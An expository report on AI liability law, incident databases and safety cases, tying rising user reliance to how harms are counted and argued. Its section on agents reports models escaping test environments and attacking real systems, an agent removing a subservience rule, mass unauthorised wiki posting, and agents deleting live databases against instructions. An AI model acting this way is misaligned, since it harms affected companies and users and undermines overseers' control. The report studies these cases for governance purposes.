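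In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention. The manual restricted the steering feature to motorways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. The system had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and started again. Tesla replied that it did not have to build a car that prevented every kind of misuse.

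Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go ahead because a jury could reasonably accept them. She did not decide which of Florida's two design tests the evidence met.

The name Autopilot mattered most to the claim about warnings. A company need not warn people of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the right question was whether it was obvious that people should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a crash. The name arguably overstated what the car could do, and Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought it meant the car could drive itself. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers.

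There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. This did not affect whether the danger was obvious, because that depends on what a reasonable person would think. Bloom dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. Marketing can therefore help to show that a danger was not obvious even if it never reached the driver or the victims, but they may not be able to sue over the marketing itself.

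McGee's beliefs did matter to whether he already knew the danger, and his testimony was mixed. He knew that driving safely was his job, a correct normative belief, and that the car would not stop for signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, an incorrect predictive belief. Bloom thought a jury could find that he had not fully understood the risk.

Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both and seemed clear, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs argued, however, that Tesla had made the manual hard to find on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the question to the jury.

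In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver found 67% responsible would have received nothing. A user may therefore get no compensation even if the product's name encouraged them to rely on it too much.

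In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict holds a 2019 car to an unreasonable standard. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber says ordinary consumers would not have expected these features because they were not standard in 2019. It adds that braking for more hazards could have caused crashes by making the car stop for things that weren't there. Before the trial, the plaintiffs had argued that Cadillac's Super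 Cruise already restricted where drivers could use it, and that US accident investigators had recommended such restrictions in 2017.

The Chamber is right that courts should not judge a 2019 car by the features of 2026, but people can expect a result without expecting the feature that produces it. A driver who has never heard of software that restricts Autopilot to certain roads may still assume that Tesla would not offer Autopilot on a road it could not handle. Tesla's surveys are better evidence of whether that assumption was common among consumers in 2019 than a list of other cars' features. The list is more relevant to the risk-utility test, where a rival's working system helps to show that a safer design was possible.

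### Chatbots as products

American courts have had less opportunity to decide what safety people may expect from a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the app heavily, died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was preliminary, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective or how safe its users could expect it to be.

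The European directive similarly treats software, but not information, as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. A court might find it difficult to classify a chatbot's answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the answer is information, like a sentence in a book, but also the behaviour of software.

Greater familiarity with chatbots could help or hurt an injured person's lawsuit. In the Tesla case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited the Garcia ruling for the rule that people who already know a product's risks cannot blame their injury on a missing warning. Claims about missing warnings will therefore become harder to win as more people learn that chatbots make things up. Design claims may become easier to win if the same people also come to expect that a chatbot will not invent a dosage.

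### One injury under both systems

Suppose a vendor sells a doctor's office the transcription software from the first section in January 2027. The vendor presents it as a way to sort voicemails and tells staff to listen to the recording of any message about medicine. In May 2030, a patient with a penicillin allergy leaves a message on a bad line. The software transcribes "can't" as "can", the nurse does not play the recording, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient's losses come to 1 million euros or dollars. By then, most rival products highlight doubtful words in messages about medicine, though none did in 2027.

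The table gives the likely results, assuming that a Florida jury would hold the office 60% responsible and the vendor 40%.

| Software in use in May 2030 | Standard applied in the EU | Vendor pays in the EU | Standard applied in Florida | Vendor pays in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 model that the vendor cannot update | 2027 | Nothing | 2027 | Nothing |
| 2027 model that the vendor could update | 2030 | €1 million | 2027 | Nothing |
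| New model from March 2030 | 2030 | €1 million | Probably 2030 | $400,000 |

In the first case, the office runs the software on its own computer and the vendor cannot change it. A European court would ask what the public was entitled to expect in 2027, and the better products of 2030 would not make the old one defective. The patient could argue that even in 2027 the vendor should have foreseen that busy staff would skip the recordings. This argument might succeed if the vendor had advertised the software as safe to use without checking, but with such modest marketing the patient would probably lose. In Florida, a court might doubt that ordinary consumers have any common expectation of such specialised software. Under the risk-utility test, the patient would need an expert to show that highlighting doubtful words was already practical in 2027.

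In the third case, the vendor runs the software on its own servers and has just replaced the model. The new model makes a tenth as many errors, so the nurse has stopped playing recordings, but it does not highlight doubtful words. A European court would probably apply the expectations of 2030. The patient could point to the rival products and argue that such accurate transcripts would foreseeably lead the nurse to stop checking. The vendor could not claim that the risk was undiscoverable, since its competitors had already dealt with it. Under Article 13, the nurse's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because the nurse is a third party. The vendor could try to recover part of the money from the office under national law.

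The result in Florida depends on whether the court treats the March release as a newly made product. If it does, highlighting is an available alternative design and the patient has a good case under the risk-utility test. The vendor would pay only its own share of the damages, just as Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share.

The two systems differ most in the second case, where the vendor could have improved the 2027 model but didn't. In Europe the model would probably have to meet the standard of 2030 anyway, while in Florida it might keep the older, easier standard because the vendor had left it unchanged. Improving a product could therefore subject a Florida vendor to a stricter standard. The improvement should reduce injuries, and so lawsuits, unless people stop checking the output too quickly. If a nurse used to catch nine errors in ten and now catches none, just as many errors reach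 the doctor even when the model makes a tenth as many.

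## AI incident databases and what gets recorded as an incident

Few AI failures reach a court, so policymakers and researchers who want to know whether AI is doing more harm mostly turn to incident databases, which draw largely on news reports. The number of recorded incidents has been rising. Wider use of AI explains part of the rise, but people may also be reporting problems they once put up with. Researchers can't separate these two causes using the databases, which seldom record how much people use a system or what its users expected of it.

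### Five definitions of an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules for which incidents databases include and which ones companies must report by law. Three belong to public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020; the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The other two are the legal definitions of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incident" in SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models.

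| Definition | Actual harm | Near or possible harm | Breach of law | Malfunction | Allegation or publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Counts | Near harm counts | No separate clause | Not needed | An allegation is enough |
| OECD | Required | Separate category, "hazard" | Counts if the law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | One possible cause | Not mentioned |
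| AIAAIC | Counts | Counts | No separate clause | Not needed | The event must become public |
| EU AI Act | Required, and usually serious | Does not count | Counts if EU law protects fundamental rights | One possible cause | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | Required, with one exception | Counts only in that exception | No separate clause | Not needed | Not mentioned |

Under the exception in SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

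In the doctor's office, how the wrong word is classified depends on who catches it. If the patient takes penicillin and ends up in hospital, the AIID and the OECD would both count an incident, and so would AIAAIC if the story became public. If a pharmacist spots the allergy in time, the AIID would count a near harm and the OECD a hazard. If the nurse catches the error first by playing the recording, the AIID would probably count nothing. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, and it doesn't usually count a near harm when a built-in safeguard works as designed. Reliance can therefore add entries to the databases without any change in definitions, because once the nurse stops playing the recordings, errors that used to go unrecorded become near harms and injuries.

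Expectations also shape how incidents are described, since the word "malfunction" implies a standard of normal behaviour. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels this an incident. It attributes the deletion to a malfunction in which the model misinterpreted users' instructions and permissions, though the same deletion would have been good service if the users had asked for it.

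The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes breaches of law, so it depends partly on normative expectations, which legislators shape by deciding what people may count on. If a country gives workers the right to have a person review an automated dismissal, a dismissal without review can become an incident, even though it would have been legal the year before.

The AIID's threshold for harm leaves the most room for judgement. Atherton and McGregor exclude "ordinary friction", such as annoyance or a service outage with no serious effects, and what seems ordinary depends on what people are used to. They also describe a failure as a harmful result contrary to the intended task or "reasonable expectations", but only as an aid to analysis. An event doesn't have to meet that description to enter the database.

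### What the law requires companies to report

California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027. An earlier version of the act tied its definition of a safety incident to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators replaced that definition with California's.

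In the EU, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadline for these reports is 15 days, or 10 after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The requirement for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, so it may apply to few companies so far.

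*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Older industry-specific rules still apply, such as the US requirement that driverless car companies report crashes. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to publish AI incident reports, and the EU authorities that receive them have no mandate to combine or share them. The public record therefore still depends mainly on journalists and the people who submit their stories to a database.

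### From an event to a record

Before an event is recorded as an incident, someone has to notice it, judge it to be a mistake, and tell a journalist or a database, and then an editor has to accept it. Each step can fail. A doctor might blame a patient's reaction on something else. A nurse might notice a wrong word but consider such mistakes normal. A newspaper might run the story only if its readers would find it surprising. Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for people to notice failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

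The AIID's editors check whether a submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. They do not decide whether every allegation is true. Fairly few people submit most of the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Most submitters had contributed a single report, while a handful had contributed hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors.

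Small changes in attitude can add up over these steps. If half of all events get through each of four steps, one in 16 becomes a record. If everyone involved becomes slightly more critical of AI and 60% get through each step, about one in eight does. The record doubles although nobody's standard has moved very far. (These figures are invented.)

### How the AIID and the OECD monitor group reports

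The AI Incident Database (AIID) distinguishes incidents, which are events, from reports, which are sources describing them, such as news articles or court filings. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. They call a separate event a "variant" if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. In the data that Richards and colleagues used, each incident had between one and 58 reports.

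The OECD monitor is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, which runs daily:

1. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and the monitor retrieves those with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
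3. The models also label each article, and an event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as severity from the three top-ranked articles.
5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A fatal crash, a lawsuit six months later and a verdict two years after that could become three entries in the monitor but would be one in the AIID, though the monitor's similarity check should catch some repeats. The monitor probably over-counts incidents most when their legal and political aftermath is longest.

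The labels also depend on how journalists describe an event. An event covered by three articles is labeled a hazard if two of them read like warnings about what might happen, even if the third describes an injury.

### What the taxonomies leave out

Once an event is in a database, researchers sort it by cause or by harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, built a harm taxonomy that separates tangible from intangible harm, and actual from potential harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault caused the problem, and marks each entry as known or only potential. MIT has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it was caused, and its domain taxonomy divides risks into seven areas with 24 subdivisions. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies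 both to the AIID's records.

None of these classifies incidents by what users had expected. The "goal" in Goals, Methods and Failures comes closest to a standard, but it names a task, such as face recognition, and not how well anyone expected the system to do it. An early CSET form, which the AI Incident Database still displays, has "deliberate or expected" as one level of intent. Annotators chose it for four of 100 incidents. The label combines intent and expectation, so it can't show what users in particular expected.

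*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Logs often include the user's instructions, so someone classifying an incident can check the agent's behaviour against them more easily than against what the user expected.

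Categories have to change as technology does, and each change makes old and new counts harder to compare. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When AI Fails, What Works?* when they sorted incident responses such as fines and product withdrawals. They started with an MIT list of 23 subcategories and added nine, because about 40% of the 23,994 labels they assigned described responses that the list did not cover.

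Rules for inclusion change too. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls its criteria "adaptive". In 2022 its editors introduced a separate category, "issues", after a backlog of submissions built up about risks that had not yet led to an event (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). In early 2025, according to Richards and colleagues, contributors needed only a "plausible argument" that harm had occurred. The October 2026 guide requires a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself. Editors may have applied much the same standard throughout, but a researcher comparing records from 2025 and 2027 can't assume so. In November 2024 the OECD switched its whole method from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match.

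### Agents that acted outside their instructions

Some incidents recorded in 2026 were of a new kind. In July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the tests connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

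Whether the models did what they were supposed to do depends on the standard. Anthropic describes their actions as narrow in scope because they kept trying to solve the exercises they had, but it still calls them misaligned. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was not simulated, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. The AIID normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing, so the same behaviour would probably not have been recorded as an incident if the connection had been closed.

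The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) records that OpenAI's agents also got out of their test environments and breached companies including Hugging Face and Modal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a less harmful case that was harder to classify. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

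OpenAI's agents spent months posting on someone else's abandoned wiki, which injured nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the episode does not fit cleanly into any of the European reporting categories. The episode does not obviously meet SB 53's definition either, unless the agents were deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls. Yet many people would want to know about it.

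On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Including "unexpected" behaviour covers cases that have not yet hurt anyone, which a definition based on harm would miss. A weakness is that behaviour OpenAI has seen many times is no longer unexpected and has to qualify as "concerning" instead.

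These disclosures are weak evidence that people expect more of AI. Breaking into a company's systems was wrong long before agents could do it, so the entries mostly reflect new model capabilities, as well as how thoroughly the companies searched. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its cases, and a company that never searches will have fewer to disclose.

### Failures that stop being news

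Familiar failures may stop being recorded even though they continue to happen. The wiki episode is the clearest example because OpenAI knew about it. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may not have been the only reason, since Reuters reported that OpenAI kept quiet while under pressure over the Hugging Face breach.

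Press coverage shows a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. In the AI Incident Database's analysis of journalism, robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing, while coverage of robots fell sharply. TIME reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with chatbots rose. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news coverage into 14 themes and finds that some make up a shrinking share of the total.

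A theme's share can shrink just because other themes grew faster, and discrimination by AI might have become rarer, so this evidence doesn't establish that journalists lost interest. To find out, researchers would need to measure, without relying on the press, how often the events happened, for instance by testing the same hiring software with the same applications every year.

### What a rising count can mean

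The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = E × h × s

where E is the number of times people use a system, h is the number of harmful failures per use, and s is the share of those failures that somebody records. In this invented example, use grows tenfold, the failure rate falls to a fifth and the share recorded doubles.

| | Before | After | Change |
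|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | × 10 |
| Failures per use (h) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | ÷ 5 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share recorded (s) | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 40 | × 4 |

Each use is five times safer, but total harm has doubled and the number of recorded incidents has quadrupled to 40. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs the failure rate, and a hospital that treats the injured needs the total. Neither can get that figure from the 40 records. If people had instead grown so used to the failure that only 0.25% of cases were recorded, the database would show five incidents, half the original number, even though harm had doubled.

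Rising expectations can affect both how many AI errors do harm and what share of failures get reported. People who demand more of a system will report failures they used to ignore, which raises the share reported. People who trust it more will catch fewer of its errors before they do harm, which raises the number of harmful errors. The same increase in recorded incidents could come from either change.

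Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm by looking at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these acts or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 |
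| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated share of these conversations with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | 0.6 |

The estimates suggest that the problem grew by about two-thirds, while the monitor's entries grew nearly tenfold. They also suggest that the problem grew because three times as many people were having such conversations, even though each conversation had become safer. The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI had also measured harmful replies on deliberately challenging conversations, so the percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers' model gives a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew, a 10% chance that harm per conversation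 rose, and a 32% chance that the data cannot show which happened.

OpenAI compared older and newer models in a single update in October 2025. If it graded them all by the same criteria, the newer models' improvement can't be due to a change in its standard, which makes the case more useful for studying expectations.

Incident databases are better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing how common it is. They give a minimum number of events, some idea of when people first reported them, and a record of how companies and regulators responded. Atherton and McGregor warn against using counts to compare safety rates, or treating a lack of records as evidence that a country or industry has no incidents.

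Percentages from these databases can mislead in the same way. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records about AI agents, of which 184 (38%) involved actual harm. But 285 of the records came from security researchers who disclosed a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved harm. If researchers published twice as many such findings and nothing else changed, the share with actual harm would drop to 24%, and agents would seem safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that changes in the registry over time reflect what people disclosed rather than how often agents fail.

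### Repairing the record

Usage figures would fill the largest gap, but only if they cover the relevant uses. Anthropic's search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model presumably had no chance to attack a real system. The number of attacks per cybersecurity test with an accidental internet connection would be a more useful rate, and it could be much higher. Rates of deliberate misuse are even harder to measure because attackers don't report how often they try. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

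Fixed coding rules would prevent changes in editors' standards from affecting the count. But if the AIID had frozen its rules in 2020, it would have been slow to include new kinds of harm. A database could keep an open collection with adaptable rules alongside a narrow series with fixed rules, such as deaths in driverless car crashes. The narrow series would still depend on reports, but few such deaths are likely to go unnoticed.

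When the rules change, editors can recode old incidents, as the doctor's office regraded old summaries under its new rubric. For example, editors might have accepted 100 events from 2020 under that year's rules and 450 from 2026 under broader ones. If the broader rules would have accepted 150 events from 2020 in total, the count tripled under consistent rules, rather than rising 4.5 times. Two people should code each record independently, as CSET's annotators do, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The second reviewer of the Agent Incident Registry could see the first reviewer's labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. Coders should also see old and new records shuffled together, with the dates hidden.

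Recoding old records can't recover events that nobody reported. If people in 2020 didn't report a chatbot's invented references, editors can't now count them. Recoding will therefore correct too little wherever rising expectations changed what people reported, which is the effect that matters most here.

Databases could also record the standard the system was held to, with separate fields for what the seller promised, what the user told the system to do, and what the affected person says they expected. If new records increasingly described systems that had done everything the seller promised and the user instructed, that would be fairly good evidence that people had come to expect more. Developers would have to help, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators. Sidhu and colleagues include changes to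 an agent's task or permissions among the useful evidence.

Many of these fields would stay empty, because the AIID relies on news articles that rarely include such detail. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents have received a statement from a developer or deployer since the database's editors began seeking them. A person's account of what they expected is also weaker evidence than a manual or a log, because someone who has just lost a year's files, for example, may overstate how much they trusted the system.

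### The case against defining incidents by expectations

Incident databases can record users' expectations without using them to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, as events that caused harm or could have done so. This definition has the advantage of covering people who had no expectations of the system because they never chose to use it. Richards and colleagues identified harmed groups that include employees, passers-by and nature, such as rhinos that came to harm after an AI system missed poachers.

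A test based on expectations would also reward companies for lowering them. OpenAI had warned users of potential risks before GPT-5.6 deleted their files. Anyone who read the warning had some reason to expect such a loss, but the loss was no smaller. The same problem would arise with any harm that became common enough for people to expect it. If everyone came to expect facial recognition to identify the wrong suspects, the database would stop recording the resulting wrongful arrests even as they became more common.

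A definition based only on harm has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the wiki and other early warnings. These belong in a separate category, like the OECD's "hazards" or the AIID's "issues", and whether a system followed its instructions is a better test for them than whether its behavior was surprising. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Those instructions were enough to show that the agent had gone wrong, no matter how reliable the user had thought it was.

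## Safety cases when users come to rely on a system more

Incident databases record harm after it happens, but a developer has to decide before release whether a system is safe enough. To support this decision, some developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument may depend on how carefully people use the system, and they may become less careful as it improves, so improving a model can invalidate its safety case. Competition can also affect what a developer accepts as safe, because several AI companies may weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with less protection.

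### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases became common in Britain after major industrial accidents. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit a safety case to the regulator. Besides following detailed rules, an operator now had to explain why its own platform was safe, and the regulator could reject the explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted the method.

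The top claim of a safety case is the conclusion it has to support, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to operate". The context describes the system, its users and its surroundings. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports the smaller claims. Assumptions are statements the writer relies on without proving. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a slightly different list, which includes the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough.

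A safety case can look complete and still be worthless. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. To guard against this, the process described by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a separate "red team" that tries to find flaws in the case and either returns it to the writer or passes it to the decision-maker.

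### How AI developers use safety cases

Two papers extended the method to the most advanced AI models in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers could begin with arguments about inability, which they were already testing for, and use arguments about safeguards once models became more dangerous.

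Google now requires a safety case when one of its models reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) generally allows the release of such a model only after an internal governance body has reviewed the safety case and accepted the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly bases its argument about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

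Safety cases for AI systems are harder to maintain than those for older technology. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. Developers keep changing AI models and discover some of their capabilities only after training or release. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when the model changes.

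*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that one of its models cannot secretly work against its developers. The reviewers argue that a safety case for a system in use should state when it must be reassessed and when it no longer holds. Otherwise, even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. Their reasons for reassessment include new versions, jumps in capability and wider deployment. Growing trust among existing users would be easier to miss than these changes.

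### A case for an assistant that answers medical questions

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers consumers' medical questions. The table gives a short safety case for it, with invented numbers.

| Part | Content | Where expectations enter |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for adults with general questions about symptoms and medicines | Intended use |
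| Objective | At most 3 answers in 1,000 lead to harm | Level of acceptable risk |
| Context | Version 1 of the model, in a phone app that shows its sources | |
| Claim 1 | At most 2% of answers are dangerously wrong | |
| Evidence | Doctors graded answers to questions from a pilot group | |
| Claim 2 | Users act on at most 10% of the dangerously wrong answers without checking them | Reliance |
| Evidence | Researchers followed the pilot group for four weeks | |
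| Assumptions | Users keep checking as often as the pilot group did, and a check always reveals the error | Reliance |
| Argument | 10% of 2% is 2 in 1,000, which is below the limit of 3 | |

The limit of 3 in 1,000 is a judgement about how much harm people should have to accept. It is far too lenient for a real product, since a million answers a day could harm 3,000 people each day. The company could instead have based the limit on a comparator, such as the harm people suffer when they look up symptoms with a search engine. Either way, the public may later reject the limit if people come to expect more of medical AI.

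The way people use a system can change without the company deciding to change it. Someone who starts by asking what might cause a rash may, after months of good answers, ask whether to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. The doctors who graded the pilot answers saw few questions like the second one, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles them. Writing "general questions only" in the safety case will not stop people from asking such questions.

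The checking assumption is the most fragile part, because it depends on what users predict the assistant will do. If e is the share of answers that are dangerously wrong, and u is the share of those that users act on without checking, then

harmful answers per answer given = e × u

Version 1 gives 2% × 10%, or 2 in 1,000. The company then releases version 2, which makes half as many dangerous errors. Users notice that it is nearly always right, and the share they act on without checking rises from 10% to 40%.

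| | Dangerously wrong, per 1,000 answers | Acted on without checking | Harmful, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Version 2, if users check as before | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Version 2, with less checking | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The model has improved, but it now harms twice as many people per answer, which exceeds the limit. A company that tested only the model would expect the result in the middle row and report that the risk had halved.

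The safety case would be invalid even if checking had declined less. If u were 20%, version 2 would harm 2 people per 1,000 answers, the same as version 1, but the claim that users act on at most 10% of dangerous answers unchecked would be false. The company would need a new argument, but not necessarily a new product. At an error rate of 1%, u can rise to 30% before harm reaches the limit, and at 0.5% it can rise to 60%. Below 0.3%, the assistant would meet the limit even if nobody checked anything.

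Experiments on complacency make it plausible that users check answers less as a system becomes more accurate, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. Measuring the average amount of checking would not be enough to estimate u, because u concerns only the dangerous answers. Users may check those more often than others because some of them look odd. If a better model's remaining errors are more convincing, u could rise even if users check just as many answers overall.

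The result also depends on the assumption that a check always reveals the error. A person might check with another chatbot that makes the same mistake. If checks miss a share m of the errors, the formula becomes

e × (u + (1 − u) × m)

With m at 20%, version 1 leads to 5.6 harmful answers per 1,000 and version 2 to 5.2. Version 2 is slightly safer because the checks users gave up were not very good. But both versions exceed the limit, so the original safety case was wrong.

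The calculation leaves out the assistant's benefits. Without it, some users might have ignored a serious symptom, and the company could reasonably argue that helping them justifies 4 harmful answers in 1,000. That would be a different top claim, and the company should have to defend it openly instead of just raising the limit after the old case failed.

### Monitoring the assumptions

UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to keep checking a safety case after release. Developers do this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, and someone has to investigate even if nobody has been hurt. For the medical assistant, a rise in u would count as a breach even before any user took a wrong dose.

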